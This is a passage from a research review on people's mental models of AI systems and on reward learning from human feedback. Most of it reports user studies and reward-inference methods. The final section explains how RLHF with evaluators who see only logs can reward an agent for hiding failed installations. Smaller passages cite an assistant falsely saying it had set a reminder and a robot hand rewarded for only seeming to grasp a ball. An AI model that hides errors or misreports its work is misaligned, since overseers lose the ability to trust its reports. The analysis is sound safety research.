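| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when mistakes were weighted most heavily. Alpaca scored worst on the first measure and best on the second. Respondents did not know which model they were judging, so a stronger model could raise their expectations only by getting more of the sample questions right. Those right answers made people more confident in general, including about questions the model would get wrong. In one case, people saw Llama-2 (70B) keep track of football players who swapped positions and became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it failed to do.

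However, the differences at the 99% threshold are small. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Judging by the figures, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca a chance only one or two percentage points lower. The beliefs were BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs, and no respondent handed any work to a model. All eight models are obsolete, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The argument about A and B doesn't depend on the ranking, and applies to any system whose strengths and weaknesses aren't where people expect them to be.

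### Later experiments on how people generalise

People tend to judge an AI's ability by how hard its tasks are for humans. In lab experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people take an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it is bad overall, and success on a hard one as strong evidence that it is good. This can lead them to reject a useful system, because an AI can fail at something easy and still do well elsewhere.

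It is less clear that the difficulty of the tasks an AI gets wrong affects what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance, although they did have a detectable effect on how useful participants said AI was. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, which may have distracted them from which diagrams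 it got wrong.

People also carry expectations over from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each item, participants saw whether the assistant had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right next time. Each additional 10 points in a participant's final rating on one task went with a first rating 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues treat ignoring earlier tasks completely as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at another, and participants had no way to know that this assistant's accuracy had been set separately for each task.

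The same experiment measured how fast people learn within a task. The comparison was with Bayes' rule, which sets how far a belief should move on new evidence. If a person's starting belief p₀ is worth S earlier observations, then after c right answers and w wrong ones it should be

p = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + w)

Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after one mistake. The researchers estimated S for most participants by asking what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. On average, people's ratings moved only about half as far as the rule required, so this person would drop only to about 67%.

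That average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of ratings did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the rule required. The 95% figure leaves out every rating that didn't change, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start. An unchanged rating also doesn't prove that a belief stayed the same, since someone whose confidence falls from 70% to 68% may well leave the slider at 70.

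People also learn differently about AI than about each other. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. Past success raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. So designers can't assume that users will learn about an agent the way they would learn about a new colleague.

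### Perceived ability as a hidden number

A person who predicts that an AI will score badly may think the AI is weak or the questions are hard. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, separate the two with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to work out how able students are and how difficult exam questions are from the same set of results. Its basic formula is

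x_ij = f(a_i − d_j)

where x_ij is the number of questions that person i gets right in problem set j, a_i is the person's ability, d_j is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference into a score with some randomness. Ability and difficulty are latent, which means that nobody observes them directly. A program finds the values that best account for all the scores together.

Kelly and colleagues applied the formula three times. They used it on participants' actual scores, on the scores participants thought they had got, and on the scores they thought someone else had got:

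own actual score: f(a_i − d_j)

own estimated score: f(aˢ_i − dˢ_j)

estimated score of the other: f(aᵒ_i − dᵒ_j)

The letter i always refers to the same participant, so aᵒ_i is the ability that participant i believes the other participant has. When the other is an AI, aᵒ and dᵒ describe a small part of M_H, the person's model of the agent.

In the experiment, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the people used for comparison, so any large difference between the estimates for AI and for other people had to come from what participants believed about AI.

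Participants who saw no true scores rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, and another person 0.8 points above. Feedback reduced the gap within four to six sets, but after all 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human. Comparing versions of the formula was also a way to test how people arrived at these estimates. The version that best fitted estimates of other people started from the participant's own ability and added a constant difference, while the best one for the AI had no link to the participant's view of themselves.

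Participants also tended to assume that if the AI was good at one topic, it was good at the others. They assumed this much less about people, even though the AI's and the people's real scores varied between topics in much the same way. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

The overestimate depends on when the study was done. The researchers chose AI systems from early 2023 that did no better than people, but anyone who expects a current model to beat them at trivia will usually be right. The user of model B makes the other mistake, expecting uniform ability, so that mistake is more likely to matter for agents now.

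### What users of real products get wrong

The experiments so far all concerned how often an AI would be right. Studies of people using commercial products found other kinds of false beliefs, including beliefs about what the system can access, who is supposed to do what, and where its answers come from.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched a public collection of chats for requests the assistant could not carry out. It could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then checked the flagged ones. Removing duplicates and non-English chats left 754, of which 450 contained at least one such request. In 221 conversations, users expected the assistant to read something online, in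 85 to work as a calculator, in 84 to run code and in 62 to produce an image or other non-text output.

The assistant often did not correct the user. Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit statement that it could not do something. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, it replied that it had set one. Explicit refusals were most common for images and other non-text output (62.9%), and nobody who requested such output did so again in a later conversation. For web access the refusal rate was 25.3%, and 18% of the users who requested it asked again in another conversation. People may be quick to drop a belief when they can see the request fail. But users who got a clear refusal may also have stopped using the assistant, which would produce the same pattern.

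The chats date from 2023 and 2024, and many assistants can now browse the web and run code. The belief behind a request may therefore be true of one product and false of another that looks just like it.

Users of agents also have to understand how work is divided between them and the agent. Shome and colleagues asked 31 people to think aloud while using Manus, OpenAI's Operator or both to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. When Operator asked one participant to "take over" and sign in to a slide-making website, the participant thought it was asking them to make the slides: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Some participants typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others underestimated the agent. One assumed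 it would need source material for the slides and was surprised when it did the research itself.

Of the 31 participants, 14 encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. When an error occurred, Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users either did not notice or blamed their own computer or their own mistakes. Participants still rated the agents highly, with average scores of 70 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the agent and task. A high satisfaction score therefore does not show that users understand what an agent is doing.

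Seymour and colleagues found that even a roughly correct picture of an agent can mislead people. Their 20 participants used Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought of it as a search engine that summarises what it finds, which is close to how it works. But they took a citation as proof that the answer was sound, and often didn't open the link. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of thyme, judged a cited page reliable by its web address. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe "Sage and Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress.

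### What each way of measuring can miss

| Method | What it gives | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting success | A number to compare with the agent's real results | Beliefs nobody thought to ask about, and changes too small for people to report |
| Choosing when to rely on the agent, or bidding to use it | What people do when something is at stake | The belief behind the choice |
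| Interviews | Reasons, and people's theories of how the system works | What people do without thinking about it |
| Thinking aloud | Expectations at the moment the agent defies them | Beliefs that the chosen tasks never put to the test |
| Chat logs | Requests from ordinary use | Whether the user believed the request would work or was just testing |

Different ways of measuring expectations can give different results. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy tasks affected what participants said about AI but had no clear effect on their bids. Bids are also hard to interpret as beliefs. A person who cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.50 times the chance of success, so a bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance. But these participants had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. They may have bid less because they disliked the risk, or because they had to write their own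 prompts in this part of the experiment and doubted they could write a good enough one.

Interviews have the opposite weakness. Seymour and colleagues' participants said they would check any answer with real consequences, but during the tasks the citations often satisfied them. Only thinking aloud could have caught the "take over" misunderstanding, because no researcher would have known to ask about it. But a study with 31 participants can't show how common that misunderstanding is.

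Prediction tasks also miss some beliefs that matter for safety. Participants nearly always predict whether the AI will get the right answer, which measures only their beliefs about its abilities. A user could predict a coding agent's success rate perfectly and still be wrong about whether it will delete files without asking. Researchers could ask for predictions about that behaviour too.

A short procedure for choosing a method follows from these weaknesses.

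1. If it is unclear what people might be wrong about, start by watching newcomers think aloud on realistic tasks. Research that Shome and colleagues cite suggests that new themes commonly stop appearing after 12 to 24 interviews. For a product already in use, chat logs can serve the same purpose.
2. Turn each suspected belief into a question about a specific situation that a run of the agent can settle. "Will it ask before it deletes a branch?" is such a question, while "Do you trust it?" is not. Include questions about effects and authority as well as ability.
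3. Have people give a probability and a short reason before they see what happens. Then run the agent many times in the same situation. If users on average put the chance that it will ask at 90%, and it asks in 30 runs out of 50, they are overestimating it by 30 percentage points.
4. If it matters whether the belief affects what people do, add a choice with a cost, such as paying to use the agent or giving up time to check its work. Keep the prediction question, because the choice alone won't identify the belief.
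5. Ask again after people have used the agent, and on a different kind of task, since expectations carry over. Treat an unchanged rating as inconclusive unless the reasons or choices have stayed the same too.

These methods all require people who have time to answer questions. An agent at work usually has to infer people's beliefs from their actions and ratings.

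## Estimating a person's beliefs from actions and ratings

Reward learning infers a reward function from people's actions or their ratings of an agent's behaviour, so that nobody has to write one by hand. A program uses an assumed rule for how people turn what they want into actions or ratings, and searches for the reward function that best explains the ones on record. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the evidence is actions.

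The rule usually includes an easily overlooked assumption that the person knows the true dynamics, meaning what each action leads to. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood. It cleans every room except the living room, where it would get stuck. An owner who doesn't know about the hardwood problem gives it a low rating. If the program assumes the owner knows, it must explain the rating another way, perhaps by inferring that the owner doesn't care about the rooms it cleaned.

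### A ramp rated at −5

Suppose a delivery robot plans to cross a ramp, and a person rates the plan at −5. Let r be the reward the person attaches to using a ramp at all, and p the chance of a slip they believe in. A slip costs 10. If the rating is the return the person expects, then

rating = r − 10p

One person might dislike ramps but never expect to slip (r = −5, p = 0). Another might be indifferent to ramps but expect to slip half the time (r = 0, p = 0.5). Both give −5, as does anyone for whom r = 10p − 5, such as someone who mildly dislikes ramps and expects to slip 30% of the time (r = −2, p = 0.3).

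Now suppose the true chance of a slip is 1%. A program that assumes the person knows this will infer r = −4.9. That is nearly right for the person who dislikes ramps, but it mistakes the other person's false belief about slipping for a dislike of ramps. If the alternative is a detour with a reward of −3, the robot will take the detour for both people. The person who fears a slip is indifferent to ramps themselves, so crossing would give them an average reward of −0.1, and the detour leaves them 2.9 worse off per trip.

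More ratings of the same plan won't help, since every one of them fits both explanations. Other questions do better.

| Question | Answer if they dislike ramps | Answer if they expect slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the plan to cross the ramp | −5 | −5 |
| Rate this completed crossing, in which the robot did not slip | −5 | 0 |
| Rate the plan to cross a padded ramp, where a slip costs only 2 | −5 | −1 |
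| How likely is the robot to slip? | 0% | 50% |

When the person rates a completed crossing, they don't have to guess whether the robot will slip, so p drops out of the formula and the rating shows r directly.

A question is useful if the rival explanations predict different answers and the difference is large compared with the noise in people's ratings. Suppose both explanations start out equally likely and ratings vary around the predicted value with a standard deviation of 2. If a person rates the completed crossing at −1, that rating is about 6.5 times as likely from someone who expects slips as from someone who dislikes ramps, so the probability that this person expects slips rises from 50% to 87%.

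Someone who thinks the robot was lucky may rate the decision instead of the outcome and still answer −5, so the question should make clear that the rating is for what happened. Watching a safe crossing can also change the person's belief. Under the updating rule in the previous section, someone whose 50% estimate is worth two earlier observations should lower it to 33% after one safe crossing, and would then rate the plan at about −3.3. Anyone who needs to know the original belief should therefore ask about it before showing the crossing.

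### Testing whether beliefs change people's feedback

The ramp example shows that a person's feedback could mix what they want with what they believe. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) used a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University, to test whether this happens in practice.

Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. They all had the same goal, but the researchers varied what they believed about the ground. Participants saw the maps drawn either as dry grass or as ice and snow, then read one of two randomly assigned messages. The safe message described the ground as stable and the edges of the holes as harmless, while the danger message described the tiles as very slippery and sloping towards the holes.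 Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along an edge. They never saw her walk a route, so they could not learn from the outcome.

Next they gave feedback in three games, with five scored maps in each:

- in the comparison game, they chose the better of two routes
- in the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it
- in the off game, they placed up to five obstacles that stopped Elfie's plan and made her find a new route from there.

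For every map, the researchers had worked out the best policy on stable ground and the best policy on slippery ground, where there was a one-in-three chance of slipping on a tile next to a hole. They scored each participant's feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the cautious routes that were best on slippery ground, and how far they were from the direct routes that were best on stable ground.

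A mediation analysis then split the effect of the message into the part that went through the person's rating of the slip risk and the rest. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Grass | Ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in perceived risk after the safe message, compared with the danger message | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in caution of feedback per unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
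| Effect of the message through perceived risk | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Remaining effect of the message | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. People who read that the ground was safe thought a slip less likely, and those who thought a slip less likely gave feedback that favoured shorter, riskier routes. The difference between grass and ice in the third row could be due to chance. Shaheen and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on the type of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, would probably not remove it.

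Adding the last two rows gives a large total effect of about one standard deviation in both settings. But on grass only about 55% of it went through perceived risk, and on ice about a third. Some of the remainder may be due to measuring perceived risk with one question on a five-point scale, which is a rough measure of a belief. Some participants may also have done what the message seemed to call for. The researchers worded the messages as descriptions of the ground to discourage this, but one opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which reads more like advice. The researchers also randomized only the messages, not how risky people then thought the edges were, so the link between perceived risk and feedback is weaker evidence than the effect of the message.

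The experiment shows that two groups with the same goal gave systematically different feedback. A reward-learning program that assumes one fixed set of dynamics for everybody can only treat that difference as noise or as different preferences. The researchers did not run a reward-learning program on the feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong a learned reward would be.

People's beliefs about the agent's skill have a similar effect. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. In their experiment with people, beliefs about what the agent could do significantly affected which behaviour people preferred, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulations, they found that it is often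 a mistake to assume, when giving preferences, that the agent will act optimally.

Watching the agent at work may correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try the action that would prove them wrong. For example, someone who vetoes every ramp will never see the agent cross one safely.

### Inferring beliefs from actions on known tasks

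If someone's goal is known, a program can infer their beliefs from their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method based on this idea. The method reverses ordinary IRL by taking the reward as known and inferring the dynamics the person believes in, written T_H here.

The method assumes that people mostly choose actions that look good to them, with occasional lapses. The probability of action a in state s is

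π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is how good the person thinks the action is. It depends on the outcomes they expect:

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), over next states s′ drawn from T_H

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

V is the value of being in a state, allowing for the person's lapses. T_H represents the person's false belief about the dynamics, so an action that looks foolish under the real dynamics may be sensible under T_H.

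In the ramp example, suppose the program is given the person's rewards, which are −1 per minute, −10 for a slip and 0 for using a ramp as such. The ramp takes 2 minutes and the detour 5, so Q(ramp) = −2 − 10p and Q(detour) = −5. Someone who thought the ramp was perfectly safe would take the detour only about 5% of the time. If this person takes it on 8 trips out of 10, the value of p that makes their choices most likely is 0.44.

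Real tasks have many steps, so the program cannot solve for the belief directly. It proceeds as follows.

1. Record a person's actions on several tasks whose goals are known, such as steering to different targets.
2. Start with a guess at T_H, shared by all the tasks, and a separate guess at Q for each task.
3. Adjust the guesses to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, with a penalty whenever Q is inconsistent with T_H under the equations above.
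4. Use the resulting T_H to interpret what the person does on a new task.

Several tasks are needed because, if the person steers to only one target, the program can explain everything they do by attributing to them the belief that every action leads straight there. With many targets, the same set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions on every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T_H to next states that some action could really bring about. In simulations, this helped when the person's mistake was the same everywhere, such as two swapped buttons, but it was less reliable when the mistake varied from place to place.

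Once the program has T_H, it can learn a reward from the person's further actions without mistaking false beliefs for preferences. It can also assist the person directly by working out where they expect their command to take them, then carrying out the command that actually leads there.

Reddy and colleagues tested direct assistance with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Unaided players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Assisted players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale of 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

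This shows that the inferred model was useful, but not that it matched what players believed. Nobody asked them how fast they thought the game ran. A player who knew the true speed but reacted slowly might make the same mistakes, and the assistance would probably help them too, since it cut the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The distinction may not matter for assistance, but it matters for explanation, because telling someone a fact they already know won't change how they play.

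### Inferring rewards and beliefs together from ratings

Often nobody knows the person's reward function in advance. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL (Generalized Reward Learning), is designed to estimate it and the person's beliefs together. It uses ratings of the robot's behaviour, which are easier to collect from non-experts than demonstrations.

The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w · Φ(s). In a delivery task, Φ might record whether the robot is wet and whether it has spilled the coffee, and the weights w represent how much each matters to the person. The person's beliefs Θ contain one probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. The program has to estimate both w and Θ.

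GeReL assumes that people rate behaviour by how well it matches what they would expect the robot to do, given their own wishes and beliefs. For a sequence of n actions the predicted rating is

predicted rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_n | s_n))^(1/n)

where π is the policy that follows from w and Θ, again with some allowance for lapses. The actual rating scatters around the prediction in a bell curve. The power 1/n makes this a geometric mean, so a long sequence doesn't score badly merely for being long. If the highest rating is 5 and the person gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 5 × √0.36 = 3. A single very unexpected action pulls it down sharply: probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a rating of about 1.

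This assumption differs from the one in the ramp example, where the rating was the return the person expected. A score for expectedness can also be used directly as a surrogate reward, in place of the person's full model.

The calculation is Bayesian. Before seeing any ratings, the program has a prior, a spread of plausible values for w (a Gaussian distribution) and for each set of probabilities in Θ (a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability distributions). The ratings should narrow both, but the exact answer is too complicated to compute. GeReL therefore uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match among simpler distributions q by maximising

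L(q) = E_q[log p(ratings, behaviour, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

In each round, the program draws sample values of w and Θ from q, works out the policy that each sample implies, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts q towards the samples whose predicted ratings were close to the real ones and that were plausible under the prior. It repeats this until q settles.

Gong and Zhang first tried GeReL on simulated people who had the robot's controls mixed up, for instance believing that "up" moved it down. GeReL's learned rewards were 12.2 away from the true ones, on a measure where 0 is perfect. When the same method assumed the true dynamics, its rewards were 26.7 away, and it learned preferences that were the opposite of the real ones. The test favoured GeReL because the simulated ratings were generated much as GeReL assumes, from the person's reward and mistaken beliefs with Gaussian noise.

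They also ran a study with people recruited online. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a wheeled one, and the researchers had set the humanoid to be less likely to spill. After they removed careless responses, each group had 12 people. Before seeing the robot do anything, participants answered two questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

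| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much more likely is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The robot's appearance had changed both a belief and a preference, and the belief was the opposite of the truth. Each participant then rated seven demonstrations. From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred that people who saw the humanoid thought spills were more likely and cared more about the robot getting wet, which agrees with their answers. When the researchers made GeReL assume the true dynamics, it inferred that these people cared less.

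Here a false belief reversed a real preference in people, not only in simulation. But the groups were small, and the first difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. The comparison also shows only which group scored higher. It doesn't show that GeReL's estimates were accurate for any one person, which an agent working with that person would need.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

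No estimate of M_H will be exact, and even a small error in it can cause a large error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is very wrong. The construction is contrived, because the person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

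They also prove a more reassuring result. Suppose the probability of the person's actions, seen as a function of the reward, has a single clear peak (a condition called strong log-concavity). Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the assumed model's, and c how sharp the peak is. If the difference comes from false beliefs about dynamics,

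D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and assumed probabilities. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 800Δ. The bound guarantees that the error disappears as the model of the person improves, but it is far too loose to be used to estimate the current error.

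In the experiments, the error did fall steadily as the model improved, including with a policy fitted to how 10 people played Lunar Lander. These were easy cases, because the program had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and that nobody knows how often the log-concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

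Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the opposite order). They prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. But a wrong assumption about how noisy people's choices are does not affect the ranking, at least with unlimited data. So adding more noise to the model of a person does not correct for a mistake about their beliefs.

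A gamble shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose someone can win or lose 1, believes the odds are even, and so is indifferent to playing. The true chance of winning is 51%, and the program assumes they know this. Someone who wanted to win would then favour playing, so the program infers that they don't care whether they win or lose. An error of one percentage point about what they believe has led to a large error about what they want. The gamble is worth only 0.02 per play at these odds, but the measure ignores the overall scale of rewards, and the theorem covers every possible reward function, including those in which nothing matters except such a gamble.

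A general guarantee isn't possible in practice, but a designer can check whether the agent's decision depends on the uncertain belief. In the ramp example, the learned reward is r = 10p − 5, where p is the chance of a slip that the person believes in. The real chance is 1%, so crossing is worth 10p − 5.1. The detour is worth −3, so crossing is better whenever p is above 21%. The robot therefore only needs to estimate whether p is above or below 21%, and it should ask the person if the estimate is close to that figure.

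### When beliefs and rewards can be told apart

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates a short proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, however much of it we observe. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly if we assume that the person's way of planning ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Similarly, someone who is good at getting what they want behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wishes who is perfectly bad at it.

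Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies when the way a person plans is unknown, whereas GeReL assumes a fixed way of planning and estimates only rewards and beliefs. This rules out the most absurd explanations, but they concede that it doesn't make the answer unique. The ramp example shows this, since a whole line of answers still fitted even though the rule for turning rewards and beliefs into ratings was fixed from the start. Something has to be added to the evidence, and there are three main candidates.

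**Known tasks.** If the reward is known in some tasks, people's behaviour in those tasks reveals their beliefs, which then help to interpret their behaviour in other tasks. This only works if people hold the same beliefs in both settings.

**Varied situations.** The plain ramp's rating gives one equation with two unknowns, r − 10p = −5. If the person rates the padded ramp at −1, that adds r − 2p = −1, and the only solution is p = 0.5 and r = 0. The second rating helps because it involves the same two unknowns. If the person thinks padding also makes a slip less likely, the second equation contains a new unknown, and the two ratings no longer determine a single solution.

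**Prior assumptions.** A program can start by assuming that people are roughly competent, or that their beliefs are roughly right. When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on that assumption, so a program that starts with a high probability that people know the true slip risk will keep inferring that they dislike ramps.

Shah and colleagues tested how much such additions help, using simulated people with various biases, including too much or too little confidence in the most likely outcome. They trained a neural network to imitate how each person plans, used it to infer the person's reward, and measured how much of the best possible reward an agent could earn using the inferred reward.

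| Approach | Share of best possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assume the person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume the person plans well, with random lapses | 79.7% |
| Learn how they plan from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn how they plan without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| The same, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the initial assumption that people are nearly optimal, and the method is useless without it. Learning also did worse than exact calculation when the simulated person really was a perfect planner. The network trained on known rewards achieved 86.9%, while an exact planning calculation achieved 98.1%. If a designer has good reason to expect a specific false belief, building it in is probably better than hoping a flexible program will discover it.

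GeReL and Reddy and colleagues' method also treat beliefs as fixed, although people learn. Gong and Zhang showed only seven demonstrations, partly to limit this learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions give high reward. An observer who knows only that the person's mistakes become rare over time can identify the best action but cannot reliably recover the rest of the reward function. With stronger assumptions about how the person learns, the observer can recover more of it. The person in this analysis is learning about rewards, not dynamics, but an agent faces a similar problem when a user's ratings change after a few weeks, because the user may want something different or may just understand the agent better. Asking the user the same question about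 their beliefs at the start and again after those weeks would help to distinguish the two.

According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), even a program with an exact model of how a person forms beliefs from what they observe cannot infer what they value without some ambiguity.

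## Learning from evaluators who cannot see everything

An agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, while the person judging its work reads a short log or only the final message. The evaluator has to infer the rest from their beliefs about how the agent behaves. If those beliefs are wrong, the errors in M_H end up in the agent's training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. People compare pairs of the agent's runs and choose the better one in each pair. A program fits a reward function that gives higher scores to the runs they chose. A learning algorithm then trains the agent to earn high scores. This procedure doesn't distinguish a run that went well from one that only looked as if it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot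 hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

### Choosing by believed returns

Let G(s) be the return of a run s, meaning how good the run really is by the evaluator's own standards. RLHF programs commonly assume that the evaluator sees both runs in full and chooses by a logistic rule:

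P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = σ(β[G(s₁) − G(s₂)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better run. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the rule to an evaluator who sees only an observation o, such as a log. This evaluator has a belief B(s | o), the probability that run s lies behind the log, and judges the log by its believed return:

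G_B(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = σ(β[G_B(o₁) − G_B(o₂)])

A standard RLHF program still uses the first formula, so it assigns each run the return the evaluator believed it had. Given enough comparisons, it learns how good every run looks to the evaluator, up to a constant, and trains the agent to make its runs look good.

### A failed installation with a clean log

Suppose an agent can redirect error messages away from the log. An evaluator who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded and a 10% chance that it failed and the agent hid the errors.

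| What happened | Log | True return | Believed return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Clean | 5 | 3.9 |
| Failure, errors hidden | Clean | −6 | 3.9 |
| Failure, errors shown | Errors | −5 | −5 |

The believed return of a clean log is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3.9. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the honest one with probability σ(3.9 + 5) = σ(8.9), which is above 0.999. If they could see everything, the probability would be σ(−6 + 5) = σ(−1), or about 0.27.

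If half of all installations fail, an agent that shows its errors has a true average return of 0, and one that hides them has −0.5. But the learned reward averages −0.55 for the agent that shows its errors and 3.9 for the one that hides them, so training favours hiding errors.

A more suspicious evaluator would not easily prevent this. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a hidden failure, a clean log has a believed return of 5 − 11q, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure until q reaches about 91%. Lang and colleagues use a different example, in which a successful installation leaves a message. An evaluator who sees no message cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −5 − r, so hiding a failure gives a higher believed return than showing it whenever the evaluator's suspicion is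 below 5/(5 + r), or 83% when r = 1.

The evaluator in these examples has a false belief about the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would value a clean log from the error-hiding agent at −0.5 and one from the honest agent at 5. They would then rank the two agents correctly without seeing anything more. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general but call such an evaluator unrealistic.

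### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a run. Writing o for what they see of run s, the two errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_B(o) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_B(o))

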